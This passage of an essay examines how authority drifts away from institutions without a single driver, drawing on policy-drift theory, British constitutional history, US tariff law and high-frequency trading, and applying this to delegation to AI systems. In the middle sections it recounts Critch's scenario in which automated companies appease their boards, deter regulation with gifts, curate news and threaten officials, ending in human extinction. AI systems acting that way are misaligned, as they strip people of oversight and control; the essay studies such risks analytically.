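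Hacker accepts that policy drift can be wholly inadvertent but thinks much of it is deliberate. Eleven years later, he and his co-authors made intention part of the definition, so that drift occurs when rules are "deliberately held in place" while their context shifts. Galvin and Hacker (2020) drop that requirement in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, writing that drift "does not require active blocking", since lawmakers may lack the votes for an update or be busy with something else.

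They also say that the cases with intentional blocking are the most interesting theoretically. But if researchers mostly study cases with a blocker, we can't use their work to estimate how often there is none. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, add that Hacker's concept sets a high bar for evidence because it highlights inaction that is difficult to see. When nobody introduced a bill, it is hard to prove either that somebody prevented it or that nobody did.

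People who want change have other quiet methods too. Hacker expects their choice to depend on how hard it is to pass a new law and how hard it is to bend the old one.

| | The old rule is hard to bend | The old rule is easy to bend |
|---|---|---|
| New laws are hard to pass | Drift: keep the rule and let circumstances change its effect | Conversion: turn the rule to a new purpose |
| New laws are easy to pass | Layering: build something new beside the old rule | Revision: openly reform, replace or abolish the rule |

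Mahoney and Thelen (2010), in *Explaining Institutional Change*, give a more general reason to expect that people who benefit from a drift of authority help to drive it. They argue that institutions distribute power, and that people keep struggling over them long after the founding. Rules can be interpreted in different ways and enforced more or less strictly, and people with a stake in the outcome can exploit this.

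This supports much of what the sceptic says. Someone often gains from a transfer of authority, and those who gain can achieve a lot by doing very little, but it does not follow that they caused the transfer.

### Taking one actor away

A removal test can help distinguish causing a shift of authority from benefiting from it. The test is to imagine an ordinary person in the place of an actor who benefited, and to judge whether authority would still have moved about as far. If it would have for each such actor in turn, none of them was necessary. A coup usually does have a necessary actor, since it wouldn't happen if the general leading it didn't act.

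Whether a drift of authority has a driver depends partly on what counts as one actor. Almost any process would stop if everyone who gained from it disappeared, so removing them all at once doesn't show that the process had a driver. A reasonable rule is to treat a group as one actor only if it can make decisions together, as a trade association or a cabinet can.

The health insurance case shows why the test has to be applied to both the transfer of authority and its reversal. Without any one employer, the others would still have switched to the exempt plans. Without the employers' joint lobbying, they would probably still have switched, but Congress might have closed the gap afterwards, so the lobbying may well have been necessary to keep authority from moving back.

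Mahoney and Thelen's opening example, the British House of Lords, also passes the test. A Liberal government cut the chamber's powers in 1911, a Conservative one added peers appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members at the end of the century. Labour originally wanted to abolish the chamber, but its rivals took two of these three steps. By 2006 the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties, which almost certainly nobody had planned in 1911. Still, each step was an open and deliberate change in the law, so a process can survive the loss of any one participant even when every participant knows what they are doing.

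### Processes that do not depend on who carries them out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that pass the removal test almost by definition. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going, and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Critch calls such a process robust because it survives interference with its members, and agent-agnostic because it does not matter much who does what.

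But everyone in the group wants to go to the restaurant, so the example passes the removal test even though it is nothing like a drift of authority. To call a transfer driverless, we need to know both that no single actor was necessary and that nobody was aiming at the result.

Critch's main story comes closer to meeting both conditions. Companies adopt software that recommends business decisions, then let it manage their staff directly. Those that automate less fall behind. The automated companies come to trade largely with one another, too fast for regulators to follow, and sell people goods at very low prices. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. A legal case is hard to bring because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and the consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on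 the companies too heavily to stop them, and the story ends in human extinction.

He then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of being left behind, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules boom, and the stricter ones have to relax theirs or lose ground. The ending stays the same because competitors take business from whoever holds back. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explains in a comment posted as tkgilbert that roles such as producer and consumer account for these outcomes better than particular firms do. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment relies on similar pressure between states.

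If Critch is right, shutting down one company's AI system would achieve little. He recommends reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and giving the individual systems better aims, and he thinks both are arguably necessary.

One objection to Critch's account is that competition does not explain the harm. A company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders could also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce just as efficiently, and there is no clear point at which it would spend its resources against its owners' interests. The disagreement depends on whether faithful service puts a company at a disadvantage. If it does, competition will eliminate it, but otherwise competition does not favour companies that neglect people. In Critch's story the companies' true objectives are already opaque products of training, so they may all have the same defect from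 the start. The removal test would not detect a shared defect, since removing one defective company leaves the rest.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism of Kulveit and colleagues and of a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In their scenarios, he says, feedback only ever makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In history, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against them and fought over them, and this has changed how the technologies developed. The criticism also applies to Critch.

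Galvin and Hacker's research offers some evidence for this. They followed four long American cases of policy drift and found that the losers adapted, and that new groups formed to represent people whom the old arrangements served badly. The drift eventually led to major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. Opposition therefore matters, but it doesn't reliably win. Critch's stories do include worried officials and board members, but he claims they act too late.

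Critch's fastest story also has more drivers than the theory suggests. In it, automated organisations give homeowners cars and yachts to deter them from supporting regulation, choose news articles that make the new economy look good, and send armed drones to visit reluctant heads of state. Any one of these organisations may be replaceable, but they are plainly defending their position, and a check can respond to that.

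### The British Crown's empty chair

Critch's examples are invented, so they can show at most that such a transfer is conceivable. A hereditary monarchy comes closer to a real removal test, because every monarch and minister is eventually replaced.

In 1708 Queen Anne refused her assent to a bill for a militia in Scotland. A French fleet was heading there with the Stuart claimant to her throne, and the militia might have sided with him. No monarch has refused assent to a bill of the British Parliament since. Anne acted on her ministers' advice, so the last royal veto was partly their decision.

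Anne also attended cabinet meetings regularly. George I, who succeeded her in 1714, stopped going in about 1717. The traditional explanation is that he was German and spoke little English, though he could talk to ministers in French. He had also fallen out with his son, who had been helping to interpret. He still saw ministers in private, but his absence from cabinet suited them because they could now agree on a position before taking it to him. Robert Walpole, usually counted as the first prime minister, benefited most, but he became chief minister only in 1721, several years after the king stopped attending.

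The veto probably fell out of use because kings had easier ways of getting what they wanted. They chose the ministers, and ministers who hoped to keep their posts were reluctant to push a bill the king hated. In 1801 George III made known his opposition to William Pitt's plan to let Catholics sit in Parliament. That blocked the plan without a veto, and Pitt resigned.

The substitute then failed too, because a government needed the House of Commons to vote it money, and a king who dismissed his ministers had to find others with support there. In 1829 George IV gave way on the same Catholic question because he could not find another ministry. William IV removed a Whig government in 1834, but the Conservatives he preferred failed to win a majority at the next election, and he had to take the Whigs back. By then the veto, which might once have been a last resort, had gone unused for well over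 a century.

Convenience seems to explain most of the Crown's early losses of authority, and the benefit to ministers explains more of the later ones. By 1829 ministers were openly making the king choose between his own view and having a government. But the change did not depend on any single minister. George III tried harder than his two predecessors to control who governed, yet the Crown still lost authority in the long run because each monarch needed support in the Commons. It would be hard to name anyone between 1708 and 1835 who aimed at the whole loss. The drift had many beneficiaries, and few people today would want to reverse it, since the authority ended up with politicians whom voters can remove.

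### An emergency power and the president who picked it up

An ambitious person may also arrive after the authority has moved. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows a President who declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in foreign property, including imports. Congress meant the act partly as a restraint, because presidents had been using a 1917 wartime law for peacetime purposes.

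Presidents used the act regularly over the next half-century, for example to keep out diamonds sold by rebels in Sierra Leone, but never to impose a tariff. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He put duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10% on most Chinese ones, then a duty of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

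His lawyers relied on two words in the act, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart. President Nixon had put a 10% surcharge on many imports in 1971, and the government later defended it in court under the 1917 law, which also allowed the President to regulate importation. A specialist appeals court accepted the defence in 1975, and Congress reused the phrase two years later when it wrote the act. Mahoney and Thelen expect people with a stake in the outcome to exploit this kind of ambiguity, and in Hacker's terms the tariffs were an attempted conversion.

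Seven small businesses and twelve states sued, and on 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that the act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them, and that Congress says so clearly when it delegates tariff powers. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for only three justices in this part of the opinion, added that on the government's reading the President could gain unlimited power to set tariffs by declaring an emergency, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain him. He noted that dozens of emergencies under the act are still in force, including one declared over four decades ago.

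The removal test has a different result at each stage. The broad grant of 1977 did not depend on any one member of Congress, and nobody seems to have voted for it so that a president could set tariffs alone. But without Trump, there would probably have been no tariffs under the act, since no other president had tried to impose them.

A traditional check worked against him. Importers had to pay the tariffs, so they knew exactly what they were losing and had every reason to sue, which is how Madison hoped private interest would work. The remedy was imperfect, though. The tariffs stayed in place while the government appealed, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup* reports that the ruling gave no guidance on refunds. It puts the money collected at over $200 billion, while *Learning Resources,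 Inc. v. Trump*, a tracker from the advocacy group Leadership Now Project, puts it at over $130 billion.

The tracker also reports that the administration imposed replacement tariffs within hours, under Section 122 of a 1974 trade law. Congress had written that delegation more carefully. It mentions duties by name, but caps them at 15% and limits them to 150 days.

The Court could stop the President because it found that Congress had never given him the power to impose tariffs. If the 1977 act had explicitly allowed unlimited tariffs, he could have imposed the same ones, and the importers would have had to make the much harder argument that Congress may not delegate that much power.

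The ruling may also leave other uses of the act open. The Cato Institute's *IEEPA tariffs and Supreme Court* imagines a later president who declares a climate emergency and bans imports of petrol cars, and argues that a ruling for Trump would have shown her clearly how to do it. She might still try, because the act lists a power to prohibit imports and the Court declined to define the limits of the power to regulate them.

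### Three answers, and what could respond to each

Some transfers of authority have no driver. The board's forty quarterly votes are the purest example, though an invented one, and George I's withdrawal from cabinet comes close. Little in such cases would trigger a veto, a lawsuit or resistance from a rival branch, because no step invades anyone's authority. Of the inherited checks, only those that happen on a fixed schedule, such as elections, would still operate.

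The sceptic's view fits better where a transfer is *aided by beneficiaries*, as with the states' loss of authority over health plans. A traditional check may do nothing while authority is moving, but it can respond once those who gained authority start defending it. When particular people block a bill, reporters can name them and rival groups can organise against them. At the treaty agency, the board could ask who had paid for the study that found human review unnecessary.

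Inherited checks are most likely to work when someone *exploits the transfer afterwards*, because there is then an identifiable person, a definite act and usually an injured party. These checks still depend on limits in the original grant and on people who can recognise the abuse.

One transfer can go through all three stages. Once the treaty agency's board has voted most of its decisions away, the supplier has good reasons to preserve the arrangement. Then a new director changes the instructions that the systems follow and gains influence over all of those decisions at once. This would be a plain encroachment, and the board would have every right to object. But its members would first have to find out about the new instructions and understand what they did.

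## Why the branch that loses authority does not defend it

Even if the members of the treaty agency's board found out about the new director's instructions, they would still need a reason to object, because objecting would take time and probably annoy the director, the supplier and several governments. Madison expected ambition to be that reason. He worried that officials, and legislators most of all, would want too much power. Postell (2023) asks why, if politicians are like that, members of Congress would willingly give away their core power to make law.

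### The steps in Madison's argument

Madison's remark that ambition must counteract ambition rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Officials want power.
2. An official's own power grows and shrinks with the power of his institution.
3. So officials resist when their institution is about to lose power.
4. When every institution defends itself in this way, the whole system stays in balance and liberty is safe.

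Madison said that officials' interests "must be connected" with the rights of their offices because he did not think officials would identify with their institutions automatically. But the devices he described, such as separate elections and salaries that a rival branch cannot cut, mostly make officials independent of the other branches, and a senator who is independent of the President may still feel little loyalty to the Senate.

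A president has the strongest personal interest in defending his office, because he alone holds it and loses whatever authority it loses. A legislator shares her institution's losses with hundreds of others.

### What one member of Congress gains by resisting

The law professor Daryl Levinson disputes the connection in *Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law* (2005). He argues that officials want many things, few of which depend on how large or powerful their institution is. A member of Congress might want to win the next election, get a bridge for her district, or see a particular policy become law. She can often get all three while Congress grows weaker.

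The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule say the separation of powers has "collapsed" because Madison was wrong to assume that ambitious officials would support the power of their institutions. *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, a review in the *Columbia Law Review*, quotes them but treats the question as open, noting that scholars still disagree about whether officials act from respect for law, partisan ambition, loyalty to their institution or a wish to defend their turf.

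Even a legislator who does care about her institution's power may find that defending it isn't worth her while. Let V be the value of some power to everyone who shares it, and let N be the number of people who share it equally. Suppose that one person's resistance raises the chance of keeping the power by p, and that resisting costs that person c. Resistance pays only if

pV/N > c

For example, let V = 1,000, p = 0.1 and c = 10. A president who holds the power alone gains 100 by resisting, for an effort of 10, so he resists. One of the 535 members of Congress gains about 0.19 for the same effort, so she doesn't. The members as a group would gain 100 if any one of them made that effort, but like the five-member board, they are tempted to leave it to each other.

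These numbers are invented, and they overstate the legislator's influence, since one member out of 535 will rarely make as much difference as a president. But some legislators have more power than others. A committee chair who personally enjoyed a tenth of the value would just break even, and one who enjoyed more would have a motive to resist. If Madison's mechanism works anywhere in Congress, it probably works best among members with that much at stake.

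### When party counts for more than branch

Political parties weaken the connection further. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that parties tie officials' careers to elections and policies, which leaves officials largely indifferent to the powers of their branch. When the president's party controls Congress, its members usually do better if he succeeds, so they have little reason to obstruct him. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* reports their observation that one party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832. On this account, the rivalry between Congress and the president has been weak for most of that time.

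Levinson and Pildes propose giving the minority party some of the majority's oversight tools, such as the power to subpoena. Pildes said it was no use blaming individual members of Congress for failing to play their assigned role, and that reformers should change the conditions in which members work.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought its thesis might be overstated in places. He mentioned Arlen Specter, a Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee under a Republican president and tried to protect the powers of Congress. Specter had no notable success, so his example shows that a member of Congress can want to defend its powers against a president of the same party, but not that trying achieves much.

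Elinson (2023) objects more broadly, in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, that scholars have overlooked the fights inside parties, and that partisanship is a product of rules and procedures rather than a fixed identity. If the rules let members act independently of their party, some will oppose a president from that party. Elinson thinks these loose parties have helped protect the American republic.

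That makes the party-based account less bleak, but it doesn't restore the motive Madison relied on. A faction that opposes the president's farm policy wants a different farm policy, which it can get without recovering any power for Congress. If one of its own members becomes president, it may then find a strong presidency useful. The same is true of an opposition party.

### Whether defending turf would protect anyone else

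Even if officials did defend their institutions energetically, the rest of us would not necessarily benefit. Vermeule (2010), in *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, compares Madison's argument with the one economists make for markets. In both arguments, people who pursue their own ends can produce a public good that none of them intended.

Vermeule says an argument of this kind needs a process that turns individual aims into a regular pattern, a benefit from that pattern, and a mechanism that explains the benefit. In a competitive market, the mechanism is prices. If bread runs short, its price rises, and bakers who care only about money bake more. He finds no similar mechanism in Madison. When two branches fight over a power, nothing makes either of them consider how the fight harms everyone else.

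When branches of government obstruct each other, they pass fewer laws, which can leave people freer. But the same obstruction also blocks federal laws that would protect people from an oppressive state government or a private employer. Vermeule concludes that separated powers trade some liberties for others, with no general reason to expect the best trade.

He also doubts that the branches would settle into a stable pattern. Nobody outside the government can enforce a bargain between them, and the people who made the bargain soon leave office. Any apparent balance may be a random walk from one political accident to the next.

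Vermeule's *System Effects and the Constitution* (2009) describes the general error of assuming that what is true of a system's members must be true of the whole. The treaty board made this mistake if it reasoned that forty sensible votes must add up to a sensible result.

Grove, in *A (modest) separation of powers success story*, accepts that nobody can presume the design works, but offers the federal courts as a case where it demonstrably has. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed bills to stop the courts from hearing certain kinds of claim, and most have failed. A bill has to pass both houses and go to the president, so even a minority has several chances to block it. A large political faction usually likes what the courts are doing, partly because presidents and senators choose the judges. In the late nineteenth century, for example, the Republicans filled the courts with judges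 sympathetic to large corporations, then expanded the courts' jurisdiction when they had the votes.

This is good evidence that self-interest can protect an institution. But the politicians in Grove's account protect the courts because they like the rulings, and they might stop after a run of rulings they dislike. Their task is also easy, because they only have to block a bill. They would have no bill to block if the courts were slowly losing influence because litigants preferred private arbitration.

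### Why giving power away can be attractive

So far a legislator has merely had too little reason to resist. Often she also has good reasons to give the power away.

One reason a branch does not defend its authority is that delegating it saves effort. McCubbins points out in *Abdication or Delegation?* that Congress has relied on executive officials to fill in the details of its laws since the beginning of the republic. No legislature could set the safe dose of every drug itself. For the same reason, the overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model rightly paid less attention to a good delegate.

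Delegation also helps politicians avoid blame. If Congress sets a limit on a pollutant, every member who voted for it has to answer for the factory that closes and to the families who wanted a stricter limit. If Congress instead requires an agency to set a "reasonable" limit, a member can take credit for clean air and complain about the agency afterwards. She may even win votes by helping constituents with their complaints. Delegation can therefore help members get re-elected even though Congress as a body loses authority.

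The treaty board's members might feel the same way. If they wrongly reject a draft finding, the mistake is their own, but if they approve a wrong one, they can say that the AI systems had an excellent record.

Finally, the delegate may do the job better. Madison's design is weakest against this reason, because it appeals to the most conscientious officials. Vermeule notes that public-spirited norms can either support or undermine an arrangement that relies on self-interest. A public-spirited legislator who concluded that the president would use a power better might think it her duty to vote to hand it over, whereas a selfish one might keep it even if she used it badly, and each branch would then still have someone to defend it.

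### How Congress gave up setting tariffs

All of these reasons applied to the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934. The U.S. Constitution gives Congress the power to set duties on imports, and for well over a century Congress had mostly set them itself, product by product. Each member had a strong interest in protecting local producers, and could get that protection by voting for the protection other members wanted. This process produced the Smoot–Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, which raised duties on a wide range of goods and led several trading partners to retaliate.

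For three years, the 1934 act allowed President Franklin Roosevelt to negotiate trade agreements and to raise or lower existing duties by up to half to carry them out. He did not need Congress to approve each agreement.

A member of Congress who voted for the act avoided a lot of tedious work and could tell a glove-maker in his district that the State Department, not he, had agreed to let in foreign gloves. There was also a serious case that the act would produce better results. Other governments had little reason to bargain with a president if Congress could rewrite his promises item by item, and a president had to consider exporters and consumers across the whole country.

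Congress granted this authority without anyone having to seize it. The act was a delegation in the strict sense, since Congress knew what it was granting, capped it and set an end date. Anyone who thinks Smoot–Hawley was a mistake may consider the act one of the better things Congress did in the 1930s.

The resistance that did occur ran largely along party lines, as Levinson and Pildes would predict. In 1934 Democrats held the presidency and both houses, and most Republicans in Congress opposed the act. In 1948, with a Republican Congress and a Democratic president, Congress renewed the power for only one year. It also told the Tariff Commission, an expert agency, to work out how far each duty could fall before imports would harm American producers. Democrats won Congress back that autumn and repealed the new requirement in 1949. If members had been defending Congress as an institution, a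 change in the majority should not have mattered so much.

Congress did not lose control of tariffs at any single moment under the 1934 act, and in principle it never lost control at all. But it repeatedly renewed the power over tariffs that the act gave the president, and later passed broader trade laws, so fewer and fewer members had any experience of writing a tariff. When President Trump imposed tariffs under the 1977 emergency act, businesses and states, rather than Congress, took the case to the Supreme Court and won.

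### Loyalty to an institution

Some constitutional scholars reply that the critics go too far, because officials do sometimes put their institution first. These scholars define institutional loyalty as a tendency to judge what one should do by what is best for the institution, and to act on that judgment. The loyalty may be sincere, or an official may adopt it because the role seems to require it or because it helps her career.

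In 2012, Chief Justice John Roberts reportedly changed his vote to uphold President Obama's health care law, perhaps to protect the Supreme Court's reputation in an election year. Under George W. Bush, Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy James Comey resisted White House pressure to approve a surveillance programme they believed was unlawful. Lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments objected to the legal case for Obama's 2011 intervention in Libya, but lawyers at the State Department and the White House defended it.

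The example from Congress is the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946. It cut the number of standing committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate, gave each a clearer subject, and strengthened their power to oversee the executive. Party advantage does not explain the act well, since it made Congress as a whole more capable. But the scholars who cite it concede it is telling that they had to go back some seventy years for a legislative example. (The budget act of 1974 may be a later one.) The scholars think loyalty to the institution has more effect in the executive and the courts than in Congress, and they do not claim that it decides most disputes in any branch.

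These cases show that party and ideology don't explain everything officials do. They are weaker evidence for Madison's mechanism, which depends on officials guarding their branch's powers against the other branches. Ashcroft and Comey restrained their own branch. If the reports about Roberts are correct, his concern for the Court led him to let an act of Congress stand. A loyal official has to decide what her institution's interests are, and she may sincerely conclude that it would do better with less power.

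Uneven loyalty between the branches could also matter. Vermeule warns that such an arrangement may work worst when people only partly meet its conditions. If presidents and their lawyers defend every power of the presidency while legislators give theirs away, power will tend to move toward the presidency. The country might do better with loyal officials in both branches, or with a system that did not rely on loyalty.

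Defenders of institutional loyalty think a constitution's designers can cultivate it in two ways. The first is selection, through the rules for who enters an institution and how they leave. Someone who expects to stay for twenty years has more reason to care what the institution can do in fifteen years than someone who wants a better job within a year. The second is socialisation, which shapes what members regard as their job. An institution with one clear task gives its members something definite to be loyal to. Friendships and professional networks can strengthen that loyalty or pull members towards their party instead.

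They would increase loyalty in the legislature but reduce it in the judiciary, and they consider the executive a harder case. They value loyalty only when it serves some further constitutional purpose.

The treaty agency could apply these ideas by appointing a few former inspectors to its board for long terms and telling them that the board exists to judge compliance for itself. This would help if board members were staying silent out of indifference, but not if they were loyal to the agency and believed that the AI systems made it better at its work.

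*Separation of Powers Metatheory* reviews Josh Chafetz's *Congress's Constitution* (2017), which argues that a branch's authority depends heavily on how well its officials argue for it in public. On his view, Congress need not be the weaker branch. If voters rewarded members with votes for standing up for Congress, each member would have a motive to resist that didn't depend on her tiny share of the common benefit. But voters seem more likely to take an interest in a dramatic confrontation with a president than in one of many routine transfers of authority to an agency.

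### Why courts seldom step in

In his concurrence in the Steel Seizure case of 1952, Justice Jackson doubted that judges could defend Congress's authority for it. He quoted a maxim attributed to Napoleon, that the tools belong to the man who can use them, and wrote that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers." He also noted that party loyalty extends a president's control into the other branches, more than fifty years before Levinson and Pildes made that point central to their argument.

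Courts also need someone to bring a case. In 1996 Congress gave the president a power to cancel individual items of spending in laws he had just signed. Six members who had voted against the act sued, arguing that it reduced the effect of their votes. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court held that they had no right to sue, because they had suffered no personal injury. Any loss of power was to Congress as a whole, and both houses opposed the lawsuit. The Court struck down the act a year later, in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), after President Clinton used it to cancel benefits for New York City and a group of potato growers, who could sue because they had been injured themselves.

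When a case does reach court, the legislature's consent usually counts in the president's favour, as it did for Jackson. In an example from NYU Law's account of Levinson and Pildes, the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that Congress's September 2001 authorisation of military force was enough to justify military detentions. Even silent acquiescence can count. Levinson and Pildes also think judges have little independence from a party that controls both elected branches, so strong judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary."

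Under the nondelegation doctrine in American law, Congress may not transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else. Rao (2015), in *Administrative Collusion*, grounds the doctrine in the decision to give that power only to Congress, a body of many members, as part of a commitment to republican government. The doctrine doesn't depend on anyone's ambition, and in theory it applies even when Congress willingly gives its power away.

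The Supreme Court has made the rule easy to satisfy. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), it upheld a law that let the president suspend the duty-free import of certain goods, reasoning that Congress had made the policy itself and the president only had to determine whether certain events had occurred. Critics object that this solves the problem by definition, because on that reasoning Congress never delegates lawmaking power at all. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), another tariff case, the Court said that Congress need only supply an "intelligible principle" for the official to follow. It has struck down grants of power to the executive for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935.

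Some judges have wanted to revive the doctrine. They had a good opportunity in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Congress had set no rate or cap for telecommunications companies' payments into the fund and had let a federal agency decide the amount. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three and kept the intelligible-principle test.

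The tariff ruling of February 2026 did not replace that test either, because it depended on what the 1977 act meant. McCubbins would not rely on judges to stop Congress from giving power away. He regards delegation as a problem with a political rather than a constitutional solution, to be solved by the members who voted for it and the people who elect them.

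## Why rival factions do not stop a loss they share

Parties are rivals too, even if party loyalty has displaced loyalty to a branch. In *The Federalist 51* Madison also counted on rivalry in society at large, where so many groups and interests would compete that a majority could seldom unite to oppress the rest. A party that watches its opponents closely should notice when they gain power, and it has strong reason to object.

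Each faction watches for gains by the others. If they all hand decisions to something outside their rivalry, such as a set of AI systems, none gains a lasting advantage, and each may have handed them over only because the others did.

### A game with three parties

Suppose a legislature has three parties. Each can draft bills and bargain over amendments itself, or delegate that work to faster AI systems. A party that delegates gets more of its policies passed than one that doesn't. But the laws get longer and change more often, so elected members of every party find it harder to follow and correct them.

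Count delegation as 1 and keeping the work as 0. Each party's payoff is

4 × (its own delegation − the average of the others') − 2 × (the number of parties delegating)

The first term is the party's position relative to its rivals, and the second is the loss they all share.

| How many of the other two delegate | Payoff for keeping the work | Payoff for delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 2 |
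| One | −4 | −2 |
| Both | −8 | −6 |

A party that delegates gains 4 in position and bears 2 of the shared loss, so it gains 2 overall, whatever the others do. But it also leaves each of its two rivals 4 worse off. If all three delegate for this reason, each ends at −6, although each would have had 0 if nobody had delegated.

Every party in this game knows the payoffs and notices at once when a rival delegates, so the trigger and detection that Madison's design requires are present. The response is the problem, because the easiest way to cancel a rival's advantage is to delegate too.

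The rivalry itself causes the loss. If the parties did not care about their relative position, the first term would disappear, and a party that delegated would simply lose 2. Adding more parties doesn't help either. With ten of them, delegating still adds 2 to a party's own payoff, and if all ten do it each ends at −20. (That assumes each party does as much damage as it would in a legislature of three, which is probably too pessimistic.)

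All three parties would gain from a binding agreement to stop, though each would be tempted to break it. A party might also hold back from going first if it expects the others to copy it quickly, since its gain of 2 would soon become a loss of 6. But this works only if the parties care about the longer term and the first step is easy to notice, and the formula includes neither condition.

### A race for the same prize

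The payoffs in the game are invented, but economists have measured a similar contest in financial markets. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied a futures contract and an exchange-traded fund that track the same index of large American companies. Their prices move together almost perfectly from minute to minute but not from millisecond to millisecond. When the futures price rises first, a fast trading firm can sell the contract and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

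In 2005 the median opportunity of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds. By 2011 it lasted 7, because firms had become much faster at taking it, but the profit per opportunity had stayed roughly constant. Their investment in speed had raised how fast a firm had to be to get a share of the same profit.

*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a $300 million private cable that cut the transmission time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13 in 2010. Trading firms reportedly paid up to $300,000 a month to use it, but within a few years they were switching to microwave towers and lasers.

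Investors who never enter the race for speed help to pay for it. A firm that offers to buy or sell a security has to change its price when news arrives, and faster firms try to trade at the old price before it does so. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the firm can lose even if it saw the news at the same moment as everyone else. Some firms therefore buy speed to trade at old prices, while others buy it to update their own prices in time. Firms that offer prices also cover the risk of loss by leaving a wider gap between the prices at which they buy and sell, and investors pay for that gap when they trade.

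Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, later found that such races made up about a fifth of trading in Britain's FTSE 350 companies. They estimated that the races cost investors about $5 for every $100,000 traded, or around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

The trading study is only partly a case of people losing authority. Even 97 milliseconds is too short for a person to react, so firms had given these trades to software before the data begin. The study shows the effect of competition after that change. A firm that wanted a person to approve each trade could not have competed for these opportunities in 2005, and by 2011 it would have been even further behind.

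Budish and his co-authors proposed a common rule to end the race. Exchanges would collect orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, then process them together in an auction with a single price. Suppose one firm is 3 milliseconds faster than another. Under continuous trading, it wins every time. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, its speed matters only if the news arrives in the last 3 milliseconds before an auction, or about 3% of the time. Otherwise both firms' orders reach the same auction and compete on price. A firm that stopped buying speed while its rivals continued would lose trades to them, but under the common rule they could all spend less.

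### Why the exchanges did not adopt the remedy

An exchange could adopt batch auctions without a law requiring it, and one might expect competition to reward the first to do so. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) ask why the large exchanges have not adopted them.

Three companies ran the main American stock exchanges in the period Budish and colleagues studied. These exchanges charged very little for trading itself, on average about a hundredth of a cent per share for each side of a trade. They made much more by selling speed, through faster data and space for traders' computers next to their own. The researchers estimate that these sales brought in between $675 million and $790 million in 2015.

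In their model, an exchange that switched to batch auctions alone would attract investors and could charge them for the improvement. But if the other exchanges copied it, competition would drive the new fees to zero, and every exchange would lose its income from speed. If each exchange expects to be copied quickly, they can all do better by leaving the market as it is. The same foresight might restrain the three parties, but here it protects the exchanges' income at the investors' expense.

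The history so far fits the model. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had a very small market share and little income from speed to lose, proposed a delay that would have addressed the problem differently. Larger exchanges opposed it. The group that owns the New York Stock Exchange later bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

Investors could in principle set up their own exchange. Budish and colleagues speculate that they have not because the current system costs each of them so little. The same calculation discouraged the member of Congress who held one 535th of a shared power. Budish and colleagues also think that a regulator might not need to impose batch auctions on every exchange. It might be enough to protect the first exchange that adopts them from imitators for one or two years.

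Similar auctions have become somewhat more common in Europe. Cboe's *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a briefing from an exchange operator, reports that periodic auctions made up 11.3% of trading on European exchanges in April 2026, up from 10.6% in March. Some investors can therefore avoid the race, though most trading still takes place elsewhere.

### Could the economy, the state and culture check one another?

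Kulveit and colleagues consider a society-wide version of the hope that rivals will check one another. If companies hand too much to AI, governments could regulate them, and if governments go too far, public opinion could turn against them. The researchers give three reasons to doubt that these checks would work.

The economy, culture and the state can influence one another for or against human values. Cultural movements and states, as well as companies such as tobacco firms, have used their influence against people's interests. Cultural movements have justified economic discrimination and helped write it into law. States have seized people's property and used their control of information to make the seizures look legitimate. If one system stops serving people, it can use its influence to push the others to do the same, and AI may become better than people at finding opportunities to do this.

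By itself, this shows only that the check is not guaranteed to work. Influence can do good as well as harm, and governments do sometimes restrain industries.

The second reason is that correcting one system can shift the burden to another. For example, if the state gives citizens a share of AI profits, they can come to depend on the state. A government that regulates AI-made entertainment and news to protect its citizens also gains more control over what they see and say. Giving voters more power over the government would help correct that, but it would also expose the government more to whatever shapes the voters' opinions.

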